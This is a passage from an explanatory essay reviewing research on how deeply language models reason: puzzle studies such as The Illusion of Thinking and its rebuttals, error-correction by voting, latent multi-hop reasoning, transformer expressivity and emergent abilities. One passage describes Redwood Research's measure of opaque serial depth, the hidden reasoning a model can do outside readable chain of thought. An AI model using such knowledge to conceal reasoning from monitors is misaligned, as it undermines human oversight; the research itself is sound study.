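The best-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), tested language models on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target, moving only the top block of a stack.

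The researchers mainly compared models with and without long reasoning. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same design. For some tests, they added two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They analysed 25 answers from each model at each setting and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments).

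Shojaee and colleagues found three regimes. On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were ahead. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. On easy puzzles, they often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones.

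The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, and suggested a fundamental limit on what longer reasoning can achieve. A collapse alone doesn't support either claim, because a model with a good method and a small error rate would also collapse. Two other findings are more relevant.

Giving models a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Their accuracy fell at roughly the same number of disks as before. Shojaee and colleagues had expected that carrying out a method would be much easier than finding one. But models that already knew the method and failed in carrying it out would also fail this way. To rule that out, the researchers ran the same test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no improvement. However, the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries every possible move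 and backtracks from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make, so following it by hand is still a lot of work.

The first mistake also comes surprisingly early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost every time. Even a 90% success rate at that size would mean only about one error in 300 moves. At that rate, about one attempt in six would contain an error in the first 50 moves. With 12 disks, Claude typically made its first error before move 50, so its error rate per move must have been much higher than with five.

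With ten disks, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error. This is hard to reconcile with a steady method. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so a solver that applied the method consistently would do equally well on the first 100 moves of both. The samples are small, and a model need not follow the shortest route, but these results are the study's best evidence that something besides occasional slips was going wrong.

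The number of moves was also a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles, so a reasoning depth measured in moves on one puzzle can't be applied to another. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, and models typically made their first error at about move 4, yet some models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed around 100 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rarer on the web.

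### Objections to the experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* drew several replies. The most cited was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the models had stopped because the answers were too long. In a rerun posted on Twitter, one model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens, which is within the 64,000 limit, but a 13-disk solution takes 82,000 and exceeds it.

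The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models decide too early that an answer will be too long. That could explain answers that break off, but not illegal moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and noted that the first error on eight disks came around move 40 of 255.

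Lawsen also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, nobody can bring six or more pairs across the river under the rules, yet the study had counted every such attempt as a failure. The revised version leaves these puzzles out. Shojaee and colleagues replied, correctly for the models they tested, that most already failed with three pairs. The mistake still shows why a puzzle generator needs a program that confirms each puzzle has a solution.

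The third objection was about the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answered that software can also do a student's integrals, and that the purpose of an exam is to find out what the student understands. The program does show that the models can state the method, although they may be recalling a standard exercise. But the computer that runs the program carries out the 32,767 dependent steps, so the models' reasoning depth on this puzzle is still the number of moves they can work through themselves.

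Lawsen also complained that the instructions for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length. The instructions in the revised paper no longer ask for the shortest one.

Some critics blamed the collapse on randomness in how models choose their words. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness turned off, and it still collapsed, failing completely at eight disks, where the random version had succeeded 18% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Tower of Hanoi has one standard puzzle per number of disks. A model without randomness should therefore give the same answer every time, so 25 attempts are little better than one. It can also still make errors, since its most likely next move can be wrong.

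### What a rerun with another model found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model. To keep each answer short in the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Success still fell as the number of disks rose, and the model failed from about eight disks, so output length was not the whole explanation.

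The researchers also let two copies of the model take turns and discuss the puzzle, but performance got worse. The pair began to struggle at four disks, where the solution takes 15 moves. In most trials, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, so they failed at planning rather than at following the rules.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. Once the researchers used only puzzles with a solution, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs about 200 moves. This is probably because a boat for four makes planning unnecessary. Two complete pairs can cross each time and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. A boat for three doesn't allow this, and the hardest puzzles had a boat for three and only four or five pairs. Raising a puzzle's difficulty setting can therefore change how long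 it is and how hard it is by very different amounts.

### Three puzzle studies from 2026

Later researchers have used more kinds of puzzle, newer models and finer measures. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine families of puzzle: the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, water jugs, graph colouring, cryptarithmetic (sums in which letters stand for digits) and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true). An answer counted only if every step was valid.

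Reported accuracy was high on easy puzzles but fell rapidly, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that depended on the task. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and doing better on one family of puzzles didn't carry over to others. This lack of carry-over is hard to reconcile with a single scale of reasoning ability. It also counts against stages, because the abilities that make up a stage should appear together.

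The definition of the threshold is less useful. Utsho and colleagues place a model's collapse wherever its accuracy falls most steeply, but every declining curve is steepest somewhere. The accuracy of the imaginary model that gets 99.9% of moves right falls fastest between nine and ten disks, so by this definition its reasoning collapses there. They also expected a model that really reasons to get worse gradually and one that relies on shortcuts to fail abruptly. But they give the formula for compounding errors and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so an abrupt fall on the Tower of Hanoi can't be used to tell the two kinds of model apart.

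Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used 21 logic puzzles played on a grid, each at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each of four models solved.

| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 69.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

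The percentages are consistent with 105 puzzles per level, five of each kind, which would mean GPT-5 solved six of the hard ones. All four models' scores drop sharply from normal to hard, so the drop reflects the hard level more than differences between the models. The levels have no common unit of difficulty, and the step from normal to hard may be bigger than the others. Kimi K2 wrote about 61,000 tokens per hard puzzle, three times as many as GPT-5, and solved about one in a hundred.

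The study's main contribution is a way to measure the structure of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. The researchers turned each written chain of thought into a network of small claims, such as "the cell in row 3, column 4 is 9", with arrows from each claim to those that depend on it. A program checked the claims against the puzzle. The length of the longest path from a starting claim measures the depth of the reasoning directly. Unlike a token count, it doesn't increase with repetition or padding.

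Berdoz and colleagues also calculate an efficiency score. The starting claims share a fixed amount of flow equally, and the flow runs along the arrows until it reaches claims from which nothing follows. The score is 0 if the flow is spread evenly over every claim and 1 if it is as concentrated as an even flow over only the claims that state the solution. For example, if a chain of thought has 400 claims, 20 of which state the solution, and the flow is as spread out as an even flow over 100 claims, the score is log(400/100)/log(400/20), or about 0.46.

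The score had no significant link to the number of tokens. Models with more focused reasoning made more accurate claims and made their first error later. Qwen 3 gave two correct answers to the same puzzle, one focused and the other rambling. The structure of a single answer is therefore not a stable property of the model, and comparing how two models organise their reasoning would require many answers from each. Language models helped to extract the claims, so some of the structure may also depend on the extraction.

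In the third study, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained their own models. They generated 10,817 puzzles of Apple's four types, whose shortest solutions total 285,933 moves. They trained two small, older networks, T5-small and GPT-2, to predict the next position in puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, then tested them on unseen puzzles of the same sizes and on sizes 8 to 10. The table shows the best result for each puzzle.

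| Puzzle | Sizes 1 to 7 | Sizes 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 97.27% | 81.00% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.11% | 0% |
| Checker Jumping | 1.11% | 0.10% |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% |

In Checker Jumping, the networks succeeded only on puzzles that were already solved at the start. In the Tower of Hanoi, the best network solved one of nine test puzzles, and that one had a single disk. Mannem and colleagues partly attribute the failures to compounding errors over long solutions. But two disks take only three moves, and these networks had not learned the method, since a network that had would be very unlikely to fail in so few moves. They also had only 42 puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 to learn it from, compared with 549 for Blocks World.

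T5-small did well on Blocks World, where the solver only has to look at the top of a stack to know whether a move is legal. Its accuracy declined gradually, from 84% at size 8 to 75% at size 10, which Mannem and colleagues interpret as a sign that it learned the rule instead of memorising examples. Solutions averaged 5.9 moves in the smaller puzzles and 8.7 in the larger ones. If errors were equally likely at every move, the accuracies in the table would imply error rates of about 0.5% per move on the smaller puzzles and 2.4% on the larger ones. By this estimate, the network kept most of what it had learned but was roughly five times as error-prone per move on sizes it had not been trained on.

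GPT-2 solved 21% to 25% of the Blocks World puzzles at the sizes it had practised on and none at the larger sizes. Its failures at the practised sizes were mostly legal moves that looped, while more than 91% of its failures at the larger sizes were illegal moves. T5-small did better with half as many parameters, which the researchers attribute to a design that lets it compare the current position with the goal while it reads them. This looks more like a difference in kind than in amount, although the evidence comes from two tiny networks and one puzzle.

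Among the newest models in these studies, GPT-5 failed on hard grid puzzles, while GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview still failed on long or tightly constrained versions of the classic puzzles. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models that may do better, though GPT-5.5 still lost accuracy on the deepest Prolog questions.

### Missing method or imperfect execution?

Researchers can test whether a model lacks the method for a puzzle or carries it out imperfectly by measuring whether its error rate per move changes as the puzzle gets harder. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest version of this test, which used the Tower of Hanoi and asked for only one move at a time. Each request started afresh and contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next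 move and the new position. The error rates differed between models but hardly changed as the number of disks increased, and some small models without long reasoning did about as well as reasoning models.

With a constant error rate, the researchers could correct the errors by voting. They repeated each request until one answer had three more votes than any other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

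1/(1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The method used GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. A single run with 99.9% accuracy per move would have had essentially no chance of doing so.

Voting works only if separate attempts rarely fail on the same move. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times, though one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds. The whole system, not the model alone, reached the million-step depth. The harness stored the position and the researchers supplied the strategy, so the result shows that the model can execute the method reliably, but not that it could have found the method itself.

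This makes the failures in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' experiment more puzzling, because they also divided the task into short requests. They asked for a batch of moves at a time and didn't use voting, but neither difference clearly explains a collapse at eight disks.

An error rate that climbs is harder to interpret. Raju and Netrapalli gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a ten-disk puzzle with randomly numbered disks and an explicit rule for choosing each move, and asked for the first c moves in one answer. Even with the rule supplied, accuracy collapsed as c grew. A constant, independent error rate fitted the results badly. Raju and Netrapalli suggest instead that small inaccuracies build up in the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each earlier token affects the next one, until they cross a threshold and the model writes the wrong token.

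Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of noise (r) and one for the number of directions in which an error can go. If there are two such directions, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 - exp(-1/(r × c²))

The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
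| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

In the accumulating version, accuracy stays near 100% and then falls quickly, which looks much more like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli found that this version fitted almost all of their eight tasks, over about 200,000 prompts. They fitted the two numbers separately for each model and task, so the good fit is less impressive than it sounds, but it does show that a model's error rate can rise even if it isn't missing a method. The explanation still doesn't easily account for Claude failing after fewer moves with 12 disks than with 10, because similar amounts of noise should have built up after the same number of moves in each puzzle.

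The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where its errors were erratic. When the researchers made the model follow one specified digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted again. They infer that Gemini had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. A model's errors can therefore reveal a change of method even when its overall accuracy is high.

To tell whether models differ in stage or in degree, researchers can present each move as a new problem, along with the rules and current position, and measure whether the error rate per move rises as disks are added. If the rate stays constant from 5 disks to 20, the model can carry out the method but sometimes makes mistakes, and two models with different constant rates differ in degree. If the rate rises, length and accumulated noise can't be the cause, and the larger puzzle probably requires something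 the model hasn't learned. To test whether a model can find the method itself, researchers would have to leave the strategy out of the prompt.

The position of the errors would help to confirm this. Slips should be scattered across the solution. But a model that has only memorised the solutions for up to seven disks could get the first 127 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right. Those moves shift the seven smaller disks to the spare peg, so the model would only need to swap two pegs in the solution it knows. It would then fail at move 128, when the largest disk first has to move.

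## What a network can work out without writing steps down

Language models can solve very long puzzles when they write down each move or when the software around them records the moves. A model that has to answer immediately must work through all the dependent steps inside the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a fixed stack of layers to choose the next token. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a network with 30 layers can do at most 30 rounds of computation that build on one another before it produces a token.

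He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer text makes this computation wider but no deeper. It gets deeper only when the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input to another pass.

### Three lookups in thirty layers

Suppose someone asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. The question takes three steps, or hops, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before.

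In a network with 30 layers, layers 1 to 4 might work out what the question asks for. Layers 5 to 11 might then retrieve the number 37, layers 12 to 18 Nebraska, and layers 19 to 25 the goldenrod. That leaves five layers to choose the word, too few for a fourth lookup of the same length. Each fact must also be stored in a layer that comes after the previous result is ready. If the network stored the order of the states only in layer 8, it could not use it to get from 37 to Nebraska, because it would not have the number until layer 11.

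Writing the steps down removes both problems. The model writes "37", and the next pass starts at layer 1 with that number in the text, so the network can use a fact stored in layer 8. Once the model has also written "Nebraska", no pass needs more than one lookup.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) estimate in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if a network stored each fact in a random layer, the two facts behind a two-hop question would be in the right order half the time. By the same reasoning, three facts would be in the right order one time in six, and four facts one time in 24. These figures are lower bounds, because a network may store a fact in several places. The assumption that a network completes one hop after another may also be wrong, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as a hypothesis to test.

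Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure how much hidden sequential work a design allows, which it credits to Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The measure is the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through anything a person could read, such as a token in the chain of thought. For an ordinary transformer, it depends mostly on the number of layers. It sets an upper limit on the depth of hidden reasoning, and a model may reason far less deeply than that.

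### Limits on what a transformer can represent

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, ask what a transformer could compute if it had ideal weights. Their earlier work showed that without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0. A circuit for such a problem has the same number of layers however long the input is, and each gate can read any number of inputs and count them, for example to take a majority vote.

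A circuit of this kind probably can't follow a key through an unlimited number of swaps among five people, because each swap changes the situation that the next one acts on. It probably also can't tell whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another. The proofs assume that TC0 is smaller than the classes these problems belong to, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

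The table shows how written steps add to what a transformer can represent. The step counts are for an input of 1,000 tokens and omit constant factors.

| Growth of written steps with input length | Steps for 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Perhaps slightly more, but still not the one-way streets |
| Linear | 1,000 | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the passing of the key |
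| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | The one-way streets as well |
| Any fixed power | Depends on the power | Exactly the class P |

Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. They prove the gains from longer chains by showing that one written step can carry out one step of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2023), who showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a particular problem in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, that they probably can't solve without one. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a similar result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps replace layers that would otherwise have to grow in number in proportion to the size of the problem.

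These results assume that each number inside the network has only about as many binary digits as it takes to count the tokens, or 10 for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. Without this cap, a network could store unlimited information in the digits of a single number. The limits also apply only when inputs can grow without bound while the number of layers stays fixed. For example, there are ten ways to swap two of five people, so there are only 1,000 possible lists of three swaps, and a network could store the answer to each. The gains from writing steps down depend on further idealisations, including a simplified form of attention and a small change to how each layer rescales its numbers.

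The theorems do not show that training will find the ideal weights. A model can fail at a problem that its design could easily handle, so failing a test is not evidence that it has reached its theoretical limit.

### Networks that track rearrangements

He and colleagues tested the theory on a task related to the key puzzle. They trained small transformers to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Networks that wrote the running result after each rearrangement got every answer right, even for sequences of 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with meaningless tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

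They also trained networks to answer without writing steps down, supplying the correct running result at every position during training. A network with two layers could track about 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. The networks could track more rearrangements than they had layers because one layer can combine neighbouring rearrangements and the next can combine the results, much as adding a column of numbers in pairs takes fewer rounds than adding them one at a time. The number of steps that fit in a pass therefore depends on the puzzle as well as the network.

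Some networks in the study failed to learn computations that they should have been able to perform. In another problem with 60 possible results, a single pass can in principle handle sequences of any length, yet the trained networks scored only 25% at length 128. They had worked out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the sequence and guessed among the four remaining possibilities. Networks that wrote down the running result only at intervals also did no better than guessing. A four-layer network can track about 30 rearrangements at once, so it should have managed at least the shorter intervals.

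The same caution applies to the larger models in the study. The researchers put the problem into words, as a series of rotations of an object, for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With a chain of thought, the largest was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without the chain's contents, no model exceeded 3% at any length. He and colleagues present this as agreement with their theory, but the theory doesn't apply to a sequence of four, which a two-layer network can learn to track. The models also failed without a chain on versions of the problem that a single pass can solve at any length, so the limit on depth doesn't explain why they hadn't learned to do the task in one pass.

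### Questions with a hidden middle step

Most research on hidden reasoning uses factual questions. A model asked who is married to the performer of "Imagine" may answer "Yoko Ono" without retrieving John Lennon, because the song and Ono appear together in many texts. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes such shortcuts as common. It also describes models that treat arithmetic operations as if their order never mattered. These models do well on a fixed type of problem, but their accuracy collapses when the premises are in random order.

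Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models had a chance to learn to combine facts. The researchers tested them on the other 243. The models had learned the separate facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance without writing out the steps.

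The order of storage doesn't seem to be the whole problem. The researchers put the facts in the right order by training the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and the second into higher layers, but accuracy without a chain of thought stayed close to chance. They suspect that a network that has learned to produce "Hay" as an answer doesn't represent the name in a form it can use to look up something else.

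The results changed when only one of the two facts was invented. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked when that person's favourite language was released. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without a chain of thought. It knew the relevant real facts only about 65% of the time when asked directly, so it got roughly three in ten of the questions it could reasonably have answered. The model couldn't have memorised the answers, because the people were fictional.

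The experiment shows that a network can carry out a hidden middle step, although Balesni and colleagues can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. Models also succeeded with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. A test of hidden reasoning depth could therefore show décalage within a single kind of question, giving the same model a score of one hop or two depending on how it learned the facts.

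### How many hops recent models manage

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, returned to real facts but chained together ones that rarely appear together, such as ages at death, atomic numbers and award winners. The question about Pushkin is one of his. He wrote the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, and he avoided phrases that practically name the answer, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson. The models had to reply with only the answer. In a check, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first.

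The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly without a chain of thought. Some of the lowest figures are due to guessing.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Newer models generally did better, though Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Gemini's accuracy at three hops was 57% of its accuracy at two, and the same proportional drop again would have left it at 19% at four. Its accuracy fell faster than this constant proportional loss per hop predicts, which could mean that the network was running out of layers.

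Another of Greenblatt's experiments suggests that the number of layers alone doesn't set the limit. He gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need, so that it only had to look up each result in the text. When he repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of those with four hops. This network can therefore fit four dependent steps into one pass. Part of the difficulty is retrieving facts from memory, perhaps because every layer can use a table in the prompt, while only some layers can use a stored fact.

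The table's results for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include help from filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain intermediate results. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well with and without filler. Filler adds no depth, but it gives the network more positions at which to work in parallel, which may make each lookup more reliable.

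These models do much better when they can look up facts in parallel than when one lookup depends on another. In January 2023, Leo Gao proposed two questions on the prediction market Manifold as tests of whether language models would still struggle to combine facts by 2026. One asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. A model can retrieve both facts at the same time, and Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the sum right in all 128 attempts. The other asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead, number 82. A model can't look up the element until it has the sum. Gemini 3 Pro got this question right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

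On a larger set of sums like the one with uranium, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. When the models had to turn the sum into the name of an element, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The extra dependent step lowered Opus 4.5's score far more than Gemini's, although the two had scored almost the same without it.

The gap between the models is still hard to interpret as a gap in reasoning depth. It almost disappeared on two-hop questions about better-known facts, where Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini being much better at retrieving obscure facts about award winners. The Gemini figures are also less certain because nobody outside Google can switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started its answer for it and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, and he puts the risk that concealed reasoning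 greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Anthropic and Google have both released newer models since.

### Mathematics without the working

Tests based on facts are artificial, and He and colleagues also measured how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. They let four openly available reasoning models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, write a full chain of thought, then replaced it with filler and made the models answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American school competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points, to almost zero.

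He and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as what a model can solve "without any serial computation". This can't be quite right, since a pass through dozens of layers is itself a series of dependent computations. Some of the remaining answers may also come from memory, because the problems and their solutions are public. On the other hand, the remaining accuracy may be too low as a measure of what a network can work out without writing steps down, because these models were trained to rely on a long chain of thought. A model of the same size that had practised answering at once might do better.

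Some researchers test hidden reasoning by limiting the length of the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) does so, but acknowledges that an answer of 32 tokens takes 32 passes through the network. A model could do a short calculation in those passes. Two measurements of hidden reasoning are therefore comparable only if both tests allowed the same number of tokens and the researchers checked what the models did with them.

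### Is writing steps down a difference in kind?

Theory gives the best reason to think that reasoning with written steps differs in stage from reasoning without them. However long a transformer is trained, it probably can't track a key through an unlimited number of swaps in one pass. With the right weights and a long enough chain of written steps, the same network could. Writing steps down also changes how the work is organised, because the result of each pass becomes an input to the next. And reasoning in written steps includes single-pass reasoning, since every written step is itself the output of a single pass.

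A chain consists of single passes by definition, so Brainerd's objection to fixed order and inclusion applies here. Writing can also add steps without raising a task's order of hierarchical complexity.

The boundary is also sharp only for problems that can grow without limit. Real tests have a fixed length, and at any fixed length more layers can replace a chain of written steps. A sequence of 100 rearrangements is far too long for He and colleagues' two-layer network to track without writing, but the eight-layer network can track it. The two networks differ only in their number of layers. Chains also vary in length, and a transformer can represent more as it writes more steps.

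The same network can work with or without writing steps down, so the boundary between the two can't place two networks at different stages. It separates tasks that a single pass can solve however long the problem is from tasks that need a chain of steps that grows with the problem. If one model outperforms another because only the first was allowed to write out its steps, the difference comes from the test conditions.

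Within each mode, the evidence mostly points to gradual change. Greenblatt found that accuracy on two-hop questions rose smoothly as he added filler or repeated the question. On MATH-500, the largest of the four models was the most accurate without a chain of thought, but the chain raised accuracy by about the same amount for all four. A larger model seems to solve more problems in one pass but still need its chain for about as many others as a smaller model does.

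One of He and colleagues' results does look like a threshold. They limited the Qwen3 models to between 0 and 2,048 tokens of writing before answering the question about rotations, and found that a chain of thought helped only when the limit was at least 512 tokens. The jump probably marks the point at which the model has room to finish, since it can't work out the object's final position until it has gone through the last rotation, and a chain that stops halfway is of little use.

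Accuracy rises gradually on the AIME problems, which vary in how much writing they need. When the researchers kept the first 25%, 50% and 75% of Qwen3-32B's chains of thought on the 2024 problems, it answered 13%, 33% and 60% correctly. For 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems, respectively, the part they kept already contained the answer.

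## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

A larger transformer usually has more layers, so it can perform more dependent steps in a single pass. If a question needed some minimum number of layers, every model below that number would fail it, and a slightly larger one might succeed. In the early 2020s, researchers saw many improvements that looked abrupt in this way as developers trained larger and larger language models. Abrupt improvements would be some of the best evidence that AI systems differ in stage, but these jumps may have come from how researchers scored the models.

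### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores on such an ability stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. They added that nobody could predict the jump by extrapolating from smaller models, and compared it to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing.

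"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes a graph of how well models of different sizes do arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The versions with up to 6.7 billion scored close to zero, and the one with 13 billion scored well above it. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until 68 billion. Among the GPT-3 models, only the largest could add numbers with four or five digits.

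The graphs show that small models failed and large ones succeeded, but they are poor evidence that the change was sudden, because there were large gaps between model sizes. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the Gopher family had none between 7 and 280 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the 7-billion Gopher model scored about 25%, which is chance, and the 280-billion model scored far higher. A steady rise over that fortyfold range would have given the same two scores.

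The graphs also put size on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the size by ten. Suppose a family's accuracy rises by one percentage point per billion parameters. Models with 0.1, 1, 10 and 80 billion parameters score 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 80%. On an ordinary scale these scores form a straight line, but on a logarithmic scale they form a curve that stays nearly flat and then rises steeply.

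### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had often created the jumps by their choice of score. Their model starts from the loss, which measures how little probability a language model gives to the correct next token. In many experiments, loss falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters, they wrote

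loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below 0

chance of a correct token = exp(-loss(N))

If an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only when every token is right, the chance of success is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the power L. Errors compound in the same way over the moves of a puzzle. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each token right with probability exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is one billion and α is −0.5. A model with 1 billion parameters then gets 37% of tokens right but only 0.7% of five-token answers. With 10 billion parameters the figures are 73% and 21%, and with 100 billion they are 90% and 61%.

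A pass mark can do the same without any chain of dependent steps. Suppose seven models take a 400-question exam with a pass mark of 240. The smallest model has 1 billion parameters and averages 40%, and each doubling in size adds five percentage points.

| Parameters (billions) | Average score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 45% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | under 0.1% |
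| 8 | 55% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 60% | 52% |
| 32 | 65% | 98% |
| 64 | 70% | over 99.9% |

The average score rises by the same amount at every doubling, so nothing unusual happened to the models at about 16 billion parameters. The ability seems to appear there only if you look at the last column alone.

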